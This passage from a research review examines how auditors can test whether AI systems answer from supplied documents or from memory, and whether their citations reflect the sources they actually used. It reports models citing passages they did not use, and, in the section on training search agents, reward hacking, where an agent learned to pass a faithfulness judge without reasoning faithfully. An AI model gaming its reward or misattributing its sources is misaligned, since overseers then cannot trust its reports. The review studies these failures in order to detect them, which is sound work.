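| GPT-5 | Second version | 46 | 69 |

The new judges catch far more ungrounded replies than the old ones, which may explain much of the fall in the top score. They also fail many grounded replies. If they made mistakes at these rates on the leaderboard, a model whose replies were all grounded would score about 78%, not far above Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two new judges agreed with the human raters 76% and 72% of the time. A program that passed every reply, and so caught no ungrounded ones, would have agreed with them 79% of the time.

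The benchmark also provides little evidence about inference, because its designers told the prompt writers to avoid anything that required mathematical or logical reasoning. Its documents come from the web, so a model may have been trained on some of them.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built more than 3,000 test items for *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*. Each item pairs a question with two contexts, one containing the answer and one with the key fact removed, replaced or blurred. The researchers instruct the model to answer only from the context and otherwise say "I don't know". Under the strictest measure, a model gets credit if it answers correctly from the full context and declines when the fact is missing.

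Zhang and colleagues tested 39 models, all with downloadable weights. Of these, 35 were much more likely to answer when they should have declined than to decline when they should have answered. The best strict score was 64.4%, for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 with its reasoning mode on. The 27-billion version scored only 34.6% in the same mode, because it answered 54% of the questions whose context lacked the key fact. Every model sometimes answered correctly even when the context lacked the fact it needed, and in most families the larger models did so more often. The researchers call this leakage of internal knowledge. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, but guessing is unlikely to explain why the rate rises with size.

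### How judges fail

Judges do well on obvious errors and much less well on subtle ones. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested 13 models on sound and faulty citations, with the faulty ones sorted into easy and hard cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 99.6% of the easy cases and 82.7% of the hard ones, and wrongly flagged 11.9% of the sound citations. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged fewer sound citations (5.4%) but caught only 54.0% of the hard cases. GPT-4o caught 79.6% of the hard cases but wrongly flagged half of the sound citations.

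One cause of wrong verdicts is shared wording. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) describes how models learn to associate shared words with entailment because the two usually occur together in training data. The models then tend to predict entailment for any pair of texts that share most of their words. A model could therefore accept a reply that copies the manual's phrasing but changes "must" to "may".

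A judge's own knowledge can also bias its verdict. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) studied this in *Task Matters* using passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training. One passage says that people can treat most toothaches at home, and recommends polishing the tooth with sandpaper and applying motor oil. The question is whether home treatment is possible, and the reference answer is "Yes". A model repeated the passage's claims, as the task required, but GPT-4o marked the reply incorrect because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's chance-corrected agreement with people was κ = 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the people. The sample is small, and the evidence that GPT-4o's knowledge caused the gap comes from reading the cases where it disagreed with people.

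Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, ran a much larger test with 13 judges and four sets of questions. They took a question with a known answer, such as the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, and replaced the reference answer with a false one. The replacement was either plausible (another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann) or a random name from the same dataset. They also wrote one candidate reply to match each reference. The judge only had to say whether a candidate matched the reference it was given, so the correct verdicts simply reversed when the reference changed. These are the results for science questions with random replacements:

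| Judge | Accuracy with true reference (%) | Accuracy with false reference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

Half of the candidates match the false reference, so a judge that rejected every candidate would score 50% here. Llama scored only 36.2%. Even if it wrongly rejected every candidate that matched the reference, it must also have accepted at least 27% of the true candidates that contradicted the reference. Wrongly accepting a candidate is the more serious error for this audit, because the judge may miss a breach when the assistant adds a true fact from its training that the judge also learned.

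To confirm the cause, the researchers found questions that a judge got wrong and used its wrong answer as the reference. The drop in accuracy almost disappeared. The judges could therefore follow a false reference when it matched their own answers.

Changing the prompt helped GPT-4o only a little. Firmer instructions reduced its drop on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points with random replacements but reduced it slightly with plausible ones.

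Sun and colleagues suspect that the bias may grow in newer models, but they base this on how GPT-5.2 answered questions, not on how it judged replies. GPT-5's results as a judge are better evidence, and they suggest that strong reasoning models largely avoid the bias when the reference is a short answer, such as a name. This may not hold for a staff manual, which is longer and less explicit. An auditor who wants to rely on a judge could test it by changing some figures in the manual and checking whether the judge's verdicts change to match.

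### Making the model quote its premises

The audit becomes easier if the model has to show its work. The developer tells it to copy out the passages it relies on, list any bridging premises, state each step, and only then give the conclusion. For the part-time employee, the reply would look like this:

1. "Full-time employees get 28 days of paid leave a year." (manual)
2. "Part-time employees get leave in proportion to their hours." (manual)
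3. The employee works half the usual hours. (question)
4. 28 × 1/2 = 14. (arithmetic)
5. Therefore she gets 14 days of paid leave a year.

Software can confirm that lines 1 and 2 appear word for word in the manual, and a calculator can check line 4. A judge then only has to decide whether line 5 follows from the lines above it. This task is much narrower than searching a whole manual for support, and it gives the judge fewer chances to fill a gap with outside knowledge.

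*Loyal Agents* (2026) uses a similar format for AI agents that make decisions on someone's behalf. The agent gives its reasons and cites numbered pieces of evidence for each one. The judge may use only the evidence that a reason cites, even if another item would have supported it, and must ignore whether the decision was good. One possible verdict is "minor-overreach", for a reason whose substance is supported but whose wording is too certain or too broad.

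Exact matching catches altered quotations but misses misleading ones. For example, a model could quote rule 1 accurately to a part-time employee but leave out rule 2. In the legal tests in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), GPT-5 detected more than 80% of misquotations and misrepresented content, while weaker models detected about half.

Rule-based checkers are more predictable than judges, but they work only on claims they can parse. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) compares the two on scientific claims and describes the judge as a black box "subject to the same confabulation it is meant to catch". The rule-based checker found more errors than the judge wherever it could extract the claim reliably, but it caught only 31% of the errors about formation energies, a property of chemical compounds.

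The strictest check would translate the premises and conclusion into a formal language such as Lean. Software can then verify every step of the proof, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statements mean the same as the original sentences. In *ProofPatch* (2026), a language-model judge was right about this for 84.5% of mathematical statements. The human labels were also doubtful in places. For example, two translations of a textbook exercise were labelled faithful although both are false when n = 0, a case that the reference translation excludes. Sentences in a staff manual are probably harder to translate than mathematics.

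If every line passes, the auditor knows that the manual justifies the answer, but not that the model got the answer from the manual. A full-time employee's 28 days, for example, are also the legal minimum. A model that has learned British employment law may favor "28" as soon as it processes the question, and then quote rule 1 because that rule contains the number. The quotation would still appear before the answer. Quoting first may well make a model rely more on the text, since the quotation becomes part of the input for every later token, but the auditor can't tell from the finished derivation whether it did.

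### What a verdict proves

An unsupported claim shows that the model broke the rule, provided that the auditor split the answer into claims properly, judged the claim correctly and compared it with everything the model received, including the question. It does not show where the claim came from. The model may have recalled it, invented it or misread the manual. Whether the claim is true is a clue, because a model is unlikely to invent a correct and specific rule about bank holidays. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "lucky hallucination" for a correct claim that came from the model's memory rather than the evidence. A check limited to the reply and the evidence correctly marks such a claim as unsupported.

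The supplied text can support a claim that the model produced purely from recall. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* tests models with and without the source documents. In the setting without them, a judge still compares the model's claims with the documents, and every claim it correctly marks as supported must have come from somewhere else. An auditor could run both settings on the staff manual. If 90% of claims were supported when the model was given the manual and 60% when it was not, the manual made a difference overall. But she still couldn't tell which supported claims in a particular reply came from the manual and which from recall.

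## Removing or altering the supplied text

An auditor can test whether a model used the supplied text by changing that text and asking the question again. She can remove all the documents, delete passages, or replace a fact with a false one. If the answer changes because of the edit, the supplied text helped to produce it.

### Asking without the documents

The prompt for the closed-book control in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) begins "Answer the following question using your own knowledge only" and tells the model not to assume any documents. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) compares closed-book accuracy with accuracy when the model gets only the documents that contain the answer. If closed-book accuracy is high, the questions are a poor test of retrieval.

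Models can often answer many of a test's questions without the supplied text. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), models answered between 73.0% and 92.8% of the questions in CounterFact, a set of simple facts, with no documents. A benchmark can exclude such questions. *RECON* (2026), which tests how AI agents reason over long files, put 1,604 questions to three models without the files and removed the 190 that several models answered correctly. A company that uses a model to answer employees' questions about leave can't exclude questions this way, because employees will still ask them.

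Suppose the auditor asks the assistant 100 questions about the manual. It answers 70 correctly without the manual and 95 with it, including those same 70.

| Questions | Without the manual | With the manual | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Wrong | Right | The answer depended on the manual |
| 70 | Right | Right | Undecided |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | There is no correct answer to explain |

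The model needed the manual for 25 of its 95 correct answers. It may have taken the other 70 from the manual, recalled them all, or done some of each. The control shows that the model could have recalled these 70, but not whether it did so when it had the manual. The model therefore used the manual for between 26% (25/95) and 100% of its correct answers. Asking more questions would not narrow this range much, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the share that could have come from either source.

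The auditor has to compare the answers question by question. From the totals alone, she could tell only that 25 to 30 answers depend on the manual, because the two sets of correct answers might have as few as 65 questions in common. Documents can also make a model get questions wrong that it would otherwise get right. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model was about six points more accurate with no documents than with the ones the software retrieved. Asked which team the American football player Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without documents and "Not enough information" with them. If the documents did not name the team, only the second answer follows the instruction.

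Some of the 25 answers may be lucky guesses, and others may come from recall that the closed-book test missed. RECON's closed-book prompt tells the model to abstain unless it is confident, so a half-known fact can look unknown. A page can also help the model recall something the page does not state. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) roughly estimate how often this kind of test misses recall. They examined 205 claims whose key figure one model could not produce without documents. When they replaced that figure throughout the documents, the model still gave the original in 2.9% of cases. At that rate, fewer than one of the 25 answers would come from hidden recall.

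### Why irrelevant text is not a neutral substitute

The closed-book control has to change the instruction as well as the documents, because "answer only from the manual" makes no sense without a manual. Replacing the manual with an unrelated document would allow the instruction to stay the same, but irrelevant text suppresses the model's recall of what it learned in training.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) treats this suppression as the baseline for every test of conflict between documents and parametric knowledge. It cites earlier work for the claim that models disregard what they know in more than 60% of such cases. That figure comes from *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024), where it applies only to scientific knowledge and is not limited to irrelevant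 text.

To test the effect of irrelevant text, the researchers started with multiple-choice questions that each model had already answered correctly. They asked the questions again with unrelated documents in the prompt and told the model to combine the documents with its own knowledge. On one set of factual questions, five of the six models chose "unknown" between 48% and 81% of the time, while OpenAI's o1 did so 6% of the time. When the researchers told the models to write out their own knowledge first, the rate fell below 5% for all six. The unrelated text had therefore made the models less likely to use facts they still had.

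A strict instruction makes the effect stronger. The model in *In RAG We Trust?* answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no documents. Given three true but irrelevant passages and told to answer only from the context, it declined all 147 times. This is good evidence that the model follows the instruction when the documents don't help. But using this test as a control would make every correct answer appear to come from the documents. A relevant page might only trigger an answer, while the figure in that answer still comes from the model's weights.

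### Deleting passages

An auditor can find out which part of the manual mattered by deleting one sentence at a time and measuring how far the probability of the original reply falls. This works if only one sentence contains the fact. If two sentences both give 28 days of leave, deleting either one barely changes the probability, so neither appears to matter.

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, deletes many sentences at once:

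1. Split the context into d sentences. A list v of ones and zeros records which sentences stay (1) and which go (0).
2. Draw n such lists at random, so that each sentence has an even chance of staying.
3. For each list, compute f(v), the probability that the model would generate the original reply from the sentences that remain.
4. Convert this probability to log-odds, g(v) = ln[f(v) / (1 − f(v))], which can take any value and so suits a linear model better.
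5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the sentences present: g(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that chooses b and the weights w to minimize

Σᵢ [g(vᵢ) − b − Σⱼ wⱼvᵢⱼ]² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where i runs over the n trials and j over the sentences. The first part is the prediction error. The second penalizes large weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero, and λ sets how strongly. Each sentence's weight is its score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, which is why a small number of trials is enough. One of their examples uses 32 trials for a text of 98 sentences. The auditor needs the probability of the reply, however, and some commercial models no longer disclose it.

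Suppose only one sentence in the manual gives the canteen's closing time, and the probability of the right answer is 0.98 with that sentence and 0.02 without it. The log-odds are 3.9 and −3.9, so the sentence gets a weight of about 7.8, before the penalty shrinks it slightly. Another sentence gives full-time employees 28 days of leave. If the model has already learned the legal minimum, the probability of "28" might be 0.99 with the sentence and 0.97 without it. The log-odds are then 4.6 and 3.5, so the weight is only about 1.1. Both sentences state their answers outright, but the second gets a lower weight because the model had already learned the answer.

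Random deletion partly solves the problem of repeated facts. If two sentences state the 28-day figure and the language model cannot supply it from training, both sentences will be missing in about a quarter of the trials, and the linear model will split the credit between the two. The fit will be imperfect, because removing both sentences has a much larger effect than removing each one alone would suggest. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend holding out some trials to test how well the linear model predicts their results.

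They also describe a problem that affects inference. Suppose a reply reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The context gives the year of birth, but the method may find no source for the age, because the first sentence of the reply already contains the year. The same thing happens when a model quotes its premises before drawing a conclusion. If the reply has already quoted the rule about 28 days, deleting that rule from the manual hardly affects the probability of "14 days" for a half-time employee. The auditor therefore has to trace the quotation to the manual, then check the step from the quotation to the conclusion.

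### Why removal fails when the model already knows the answer

Editing the prompt cannot delete what the model learned in training. When the supplied text and the training each support the same answer, as with the 28 days, either could disappear without changing the result, so a test of whether each source is necessary would show that neither is. Cheng and colleagues left agreeing documents out of their main results partly for a similar reason.

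To control what their models knew, Trinh and colleagues trained three models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They then built contexts that mixed passages from this collection with passages based on texts left out of the extra training. After the training, scores shifted downwards for three of the four attribution methods, all of which rely on the probability of the reply. The researchers also used the scores to predict which passages the models had trained on. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Their labels record which knowledge the training had covered, not which source produced a particular answer, so the result shows only that the scores cannot identify what a model already knows.

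Abbas and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model used its documents. They sorted claims by whether the model's answer changed when they changed the documents, then checked whether removal scores could predict the result. They measured how often a score correctly ranked a pair of claims, one of each kind, where guessing would give 0.5. ContextCite scored 0.507 on the one model they ran it on. Removing passages one at a time scored 0.54 to 0.67 across six models. They suggest that removal does poorly because deleting a passage takes support away from every possible answer and does not make the model choose between them.

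### Replacing a fact with a false one

Inserting a false fact makes the supplied text conflict with what the model may recall. The auditor changes 28 to 31 throughout the manual and asks again. If the model answers "31", it followed the manual, and if it answers "28", it probably relied on recall. A related test adds distinctive words to a passage to see whether the model then cites that passage.

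A model can only choose between two answers if it knows the true one, so researchers usually run a closed-book control first. *RAG-Stress* (2026) defines the misleading rate this way:

misleading rate = (questions in K answered with the false fact and not the true one) / (all questions in K)

K is the set of questions that the model answered correctly without documents. A reply that mentions both facts does not count as misled.

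Older models often answered from their training even when the text contradicted it. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, altered a passage to say that the musicians Roger Waters and David Gilmour were in the Rolling Stones. Google's T5 model still answered "Pink Floyd". More recent models usually follow the text. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, gave six models evidence in ten languages that contradicted answers they had got right without it. The models kept their original answer in 13.4% of cases on simple factual questions and 28.4% on questions that required reasoning. The reasoning questions had yes-or-no answers, so some of the difference may be chance.

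The edit has to change a fact everywhere it appears. Abbas and colleagues replaced dates and other numbers in retrieved passages but at first left the titles alone, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029. A model that read the true year in the title looked as if it had recalled it, which roughly doubled the measured rate of recall. After they changed the titles to match, they measured recall in between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims, depending on the model. An auditor who edits the manual would also have to check its headings and tables and the employee's question.

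### How much the result depends on the test

Details unrelated to the fact can reverse whether a model follows the supplied text or its memory. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and recorded whether each model favored Warsaw or London. They used 47,299 prompts about the capitals of 218 countries, and smaller sets for five other kinds of fact. On average, the models gave the true answer for 30% of the capitals, 7% of company headquarters and 58% of official languages. The researchers also asked for the facts without a false statement in the prompt, and found that some small models never gave a book's true author because they had not learned it. Those models' low rate of recall was therefore not evidence that they followed the text.

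Changing only the wording of the question changed reliance on parametric knowledge by up to 80 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, and by up to 95 in its comparison of all 31 models. Qwen3-14B never favored the true capital with the wording above, but it did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", or the same for another country.

Unrelated text also changed how often models followed a false statement. When Fouilhé and colleagues put a passage about plant cells between the statement and the question, one model's rate rose from 29% to 93% and another's fell by 38.8 percentage points. Their models, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters, continued bare text with no chat format and no instruction about sources. The effect may well be smaller in a company's assistant, but an auditor should still test the assistant with the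 exact prompt it uses at work.

Jeripity Venkata ran a comparable test on five chat models, with 9,970 calls in all. The test used 450 questions about facts that ranged from obscure to famous, measured by Wikipedia visits. In one setting, the model saw a false sentence and then the question. In another, it answered first and then saw the false sentence. Jeripity Venkata also ran a test of 100 questions in which the model was told which source to trust. The table gives the percentage of replies that followed the false sentence.

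| Setting | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False sentence, then question | 99.1 | 98.4 | 97.6 | 84.7 | 96.0 |
| Model answers first, then sees the false sentence | 85.1 | 84.0 | 96.0 | 72.5 | 53.4 |
| Told to use only the document | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Told to use its own knowledge | 7.6 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 50.6 | 70.8 |

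DeepSeek's 53.4% overstates its reliance on recall, because about a quarter of its replies in that setting gave neither answer. When a model did give one of the two answers, its choice also depended on how famous the fact was. Llama followed the false sentence for 84.6% of the obscure facts but only 53.8% of the famous ones.

Jeripity Venkata concludes that earlier studies disagreed because they tested different situations. In this account, a document's quality matters most when the document appears alone, the strength of the model's knowledge matters most when the model has already committed to an answer, and an instruction about which source to trust can override both. The experiments support the claims about commitment and instructions, but they did not vary document quality, so the claim about quality depends on comparisons between other people's studies.

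### What a false fact cannot show

The row of 100s shows that the models followed the document when it contradicted their parametric knowledge. It doesn't show which source they used on the original question, where the manual and that knowledge agree. A model that first recalled "28" might still switch to "31" when it finds that figure in the manual. A model that took "28" from the manual might reject an altered figure and fall back on recall.

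Abbas and colleagues provide evidence that the test measures the reaction to the edit. They varied how far the false date was from the true one and counted how often two models gave the original date anyway:

| Distance of the false date | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-14B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2 | 13.3 |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3 | 17.6 |

Every row used the same original questions and documents, so the models' original behavior was the same across rows, yet the smaller model's apparent reliance on recall more than tripled. The larger model often detected the edit. In about a quarter of its cases at the middle distance, it reported the false value, gave the true one and disputed the source. The correct documents gave it no reason to do any of this.

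The auditor could run this test on her 70 undecided answers. Qwen2.5-7B followed the edited passage for 191 (87%) of the 220 claims whose key figure it could produce without documents. At that rate, about 61 of her 70 answers would change to the false value. She would know that the assistant follows the edited manual in those 61 cases, but not whether it took its original answers from the manual.

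When a company is about to change its rules, how the assistant handles conflicting information may matter more than where its past answers came from. If the company plans to raise paid leave from 28 days to 30, the auditor can put 30 in a test copy of the manual, ask the question as an employee would, and see whether the assistant gives the new figure.

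## Planting words to test whether citations reflect use

Many assistants add a citation to each sentence they write, such as "Full-time employees get 28 days of paid leave [2]", where [2] is the manual's page on leave. If a model cited only pages it had used, an auditor could tell where an answer came from by its citation. To test whether models do this, researchers copy a few words of the model's answer into a different document, ask the question again, and check whether the model cites that document instead.

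### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited document is in the context, supports the statement and causally affected it. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, so a model that recalled the 28 days from employment law and then cited page 2 has cited correctly but not faithfully. If the model misread the rule about carrying over unused days, answered "33 days" and cited that rule, the citation isn't faithful either, because the rule affected the answer but doesn't support it.

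Some software has the model write the whole answer and then runs a separate search for documents to cite. Wallat and colleagues regard such citations as unfaithful by design, so an auditor who knows how the software works needs no experiment. The harder case is a model that writes the answer and its citations together. The researchers doubt that any single test could establish faithfulness there, and instead propose two conditions that every faithful citation should meet:

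- If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach the same statement another way, for example from another document or from memory.
- If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

An auditor who sees only the replies can't check the condition about altered information, because an unchanged answer is consistent with it. She can check the condition about irrelevant documents, but that condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a citation that stays in place may still be unfaithful.

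### The experiment with Command R+

Wallat and colleagues tested the condition about irrelevant documents in December 2024. They suspected that models post-rationalize and choose which document to cite by matching words. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They gave it real users' questions from the Natural Questions dataset, each with five Wikipedia passages.

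Command R+ attaches its citations to short phrases, typically two to four tokens, such as "Emperor penguin". The researchers copied a cited phrase into another document and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was random, 57% when it was relevant but not cited in the original answer, and 55% when the original answer had cited it for something else.

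The abstract's claim that "up to 57% of the citations" lack faithfulness is stronger than the experiment supports. The 57% is how often the model cited a document that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, not how often it cites unfaithfully in normal use. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one phrase, so it may sometimes have kept the original citation and added another. The percentages leave out cases where the phrase did not reappear in the new answer. For random documents, the 12% is 116 out of 936, but the researchers started with 1,344 questions, which would make it 9%. They also ran no control to measure how often the model cited the same documents without the added words.

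### The reproduction with a control

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with a control and a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their procedure had three steps:

1. The model answers a question using only five numbered passages, and ends each sentence with exactly one citation.
2. The researchers take four consecutive words from a sentence, choosing the four with the most characters, and add them to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite. The passage it did cite stays in the prompt.
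3. They ask again, find the sentence in the new reply that shares the most words with the original, and check whether it now cites the altered passage.

One question was who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about him. Passage 4 was a plot summary of a Batman television episode that mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4. The model then gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still there and still supported that answer.

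To find out how many such citations the added words caused, Khan and Bhuyan subtract the rate without them:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

When the four words are planted in a passage that the original answer did not cite at all, the second term is zero and needs no new run. Removing the words restores the original prompt exactly, and because the model always chose the most probable next token, it would give the original answer again. The attributable rate therefore equals the raw rate, which was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The paper summarizes the rate on the three sets based on Wikipedia as "one in seven", which fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI is one in eleven. RAGTruth uses other web text and has longer answers, and the study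 can't show which of these differences lowers the rate.

A random passage swapped in from another question could attract a citation even without the planted words, so Khan and Bhuyan had to measure this as a control. It happened in only 17 of 7,625 cases across all the models they tested. With the words planted, the Qwen model cited these passages for 2.2% to 10.8% of sentences, and almost all of that was due to the planting.

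### How selection produced a rate of 79% to 90%

The control mattered most for passages the original answer had cited for a different sentence. Suppose an answer cites page 2 of the manual for the 28 days of leave and page 9 for the canteen's opening hours. The auditor adds "Full-time employees get 28" to page 9, asks again, and checks whether the new answer cites page 9 anywhere. The new answer probably cites it, because it still mentions the opening hours.

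For this version, Khan and Bhuyan selected only passages that the answer already cited, so the rate without the planted words is 100%. Planting words could only lower that rate, which is why the attributable rate is negative. The raw rates therefore don't establish constant post-rationalization, although they appear to. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations on the matching sentence, the effect of planting was positive again.

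| Question set | Raw rate, citation anywhere (%) | Attributable rate, citation anywhere (points) | Attributable rate, matching sentence only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 84.1 | −15.9 | +13.0 |
| QAMPARI | 78.9 | −21.1 | +13.0 |
| HAGRID | 82.0 | −18.0 | +19.7 |
| RAGTruth | 89.6 | −10.4 | +10.6 |

Only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate in this version. The same artefact may not explain the 55% for Command R+, because Wallat and colleagues say they counted citations for the copied phrase, not citations anywhere in the answer.

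An auditor of a commercial assistant usually can't assume that the control is zero, because the assistant may reply differently each time. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, saved the searches of an agent based on GPT-5.4 and had the model write the final answer again from the same material. Whether it cited a given document changed in 15% of cases. Those documents competed with others that supported the same fact, so the choice between them was fairly arbitrary. A page about the canteen would probably gain citations by chance less often, but the auditor should still run the unaltered prompt many times. If the assistant cites page 9 for the leave figure in 14 of 100 runs with the planted words and 3 of 100 without them, the attributable rate is 11 percentage points.

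### What a moved citation proves

The planted words moved the citation from the article about Ledger to the Batman episode, but this does not show that the model recalled the answer from memory. It may have taken the answer from passage 1, which says that Ledger played the Joker, and then chosen a citation by matching words. In that case it obeyed the instruction to use only the passages but cited the wrong one. The term "post-rationalization" includes a claim about where the answer came from, which the planting test does not measure because it tracks only the citation.

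Some evidence suggests that models choose citations separately from answers. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal computation of Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" They found that the model's decision to cite a document depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing, here Uganda. They suggest that the model can make this decision in parallel with producing the answer.

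A citation that stays in place is also weak evidence that the model used the cited page. A model could recall "28", find that page 2 matches it best, and still cite page 2 after the auditor plants a few words on page 9. An attributable rate of 14% therefore doesn't mean that the other 86% of citations are faithful.

Planting words also changes what the passage contains. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may simply be following its instruction to answer from the passages, since the words are now in passage 4. A summary of a story about the Joker that ends "Heath Ledger plays the" could pass as a clumsy statement of the answer. They did not check by hand how often this explanation holds. Wallat and colleagues have a related worry because their test assumes that the added text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer. An auditor can reduce the problem by planting a fragment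 that states no fact in a passage on an unrelated subject. She should also vary the fragment's position, because Khan and Bhuyan always put it at the end.

The best evidence that models recall answers and then cite documents for them comes from a different test, in which Abbas and colleagues replaced dates and other numbers in the documents. Some answers kept the original value. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, between 89% and 100% of these answers included a citation, about the same as for answers that followed the documents. For example, the researchers changed a date to 1866 in passages about the Seljuk Empire. A model correctly wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of the passages. If the passages had not been changed, the same citation would have passed an entailment check.

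Abbas and colleagues point out that their rates of recall and the 12% to 57% from Command R+ measure different failures. Replacing a fact detects an answer that did not come from the documents, so an auditor needs this method to check whether the assistant obeyed. Planting words detects a citation to a document that does not support the answer, and the results so far show that she can't treat the tested models' citations as evidence.

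### Whether training can make models cite what they used

Search agents are models that run their own searches and answer from what they find. Many learn through reinforcement learning. A program compares the agent's final answer with a reference answer, and training makes the behavior that led to correct answers more likely. Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents that other teams had trained in this way from the same Qwen model. These are their attributable rates, in percent, for words planted in uncited passages:

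| Question set | Qwen model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

No agent was detectably more faithful than the model it came from. R-Search was worse on all four sets, but only the difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The study could detect a change of about seven points, which would halve the rate on Natural Questions, but it could have missed a smaller improvement. The agents also had to answer from five fixed passages instead of searching as they had in training. Even so, the result is unsurprising, because an agent loses no reward for citing the wrong passage if its answer is right.

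*Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) added a reward for faithful reasoning. After each search, the agent wrote down its thoughts before searching again or answering. A second model judged whether those thoughts made proper use of the documents just retrieved, and the agent received a small reward if they did. The researchers introduced this reward gradually after the first pass through the training data. Averaged over seven sets of questions, 69.7% of steps passed, compared with 60.8% for Search-R1, and 44.7% of answers were correct, compared with 43.1%. When the researchers gave the reward from the start of training, 76.6% of steps passed but only 43.3% of answers were correct. They interpret this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

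The gain in faithfulness is less certain than the gain in accuracy, because the same model gave the reward and the faithfulness scores. The scores also measure what the agent wrote, which can differ from what it used. Another version of Search-R1, trained with a reward for correct formatting, often went straight to its next search without discussing what it had found. Only 36.3% of its steps passed, yet it answered 43.6% of questions correctly, compared with 18.1% for a model without documents, so it must have used many documents that it did not discuss. Xu and colleagues did not test citations.

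Some training methods reward citations directly. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) has a judge score whether the cited documents contain every step needed for the answer, and subtracts points for irrelevant citations so that the agent can't succeed by citing everything it retrieved. An answer the model recalled from memory can also earn this reward if the cited documents support it.

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, came closer to rewarding use. Their reward combines how far the probability of a statement falls when the cited sentences are missing with how well it holds up when only those sentences remain:

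reward = [ln p(r | C) − ln p(r | C without E)] + [ln p(r | E) − ln p(r | C)] = ln p(r | E) − ln p(r | C without E)

Here r is the statement, C the whole context and E the cited sentences. The researchers sampled up to ten possible citations for each statement, kept the one with the highest reward, and trained the model to prefer it. Training and then selecting again raised the citation score on a benchmark from 73.8 to 79.1. But that score relies on GPT-4o's judgment of whether the cited sentences support the statement, so the improvement is in correctness.

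The reward is also weakest when the model already knows the answer, which is where an auditor most needs it. Suppose again that the probability of the canteen's closing time is 0.98 with the right sentence and 0.02 without it. Citing that sentence gets a reward of ln(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9, and citing an unrelated one gets about −3.9. For the 28 days of leave, which the model already knows, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.97, so the right citation gets 0.02 and a wrong one −0.02. Training would barely favor the right page. The method also changes only the citations attached to statements, so it can't stop a model from answering from memory.

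Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting test in training, penalizing the model whenever its citation follows the planted words. They have not tried it. It might work, but the model could instead learn to ignore stray words at the end of a passage and still not cite what it used. An auditor would need a different test to tell these outcomes apart, such as changing the figure on the cited page and checking whether the answer changes.

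## Telling models to ignore what they know

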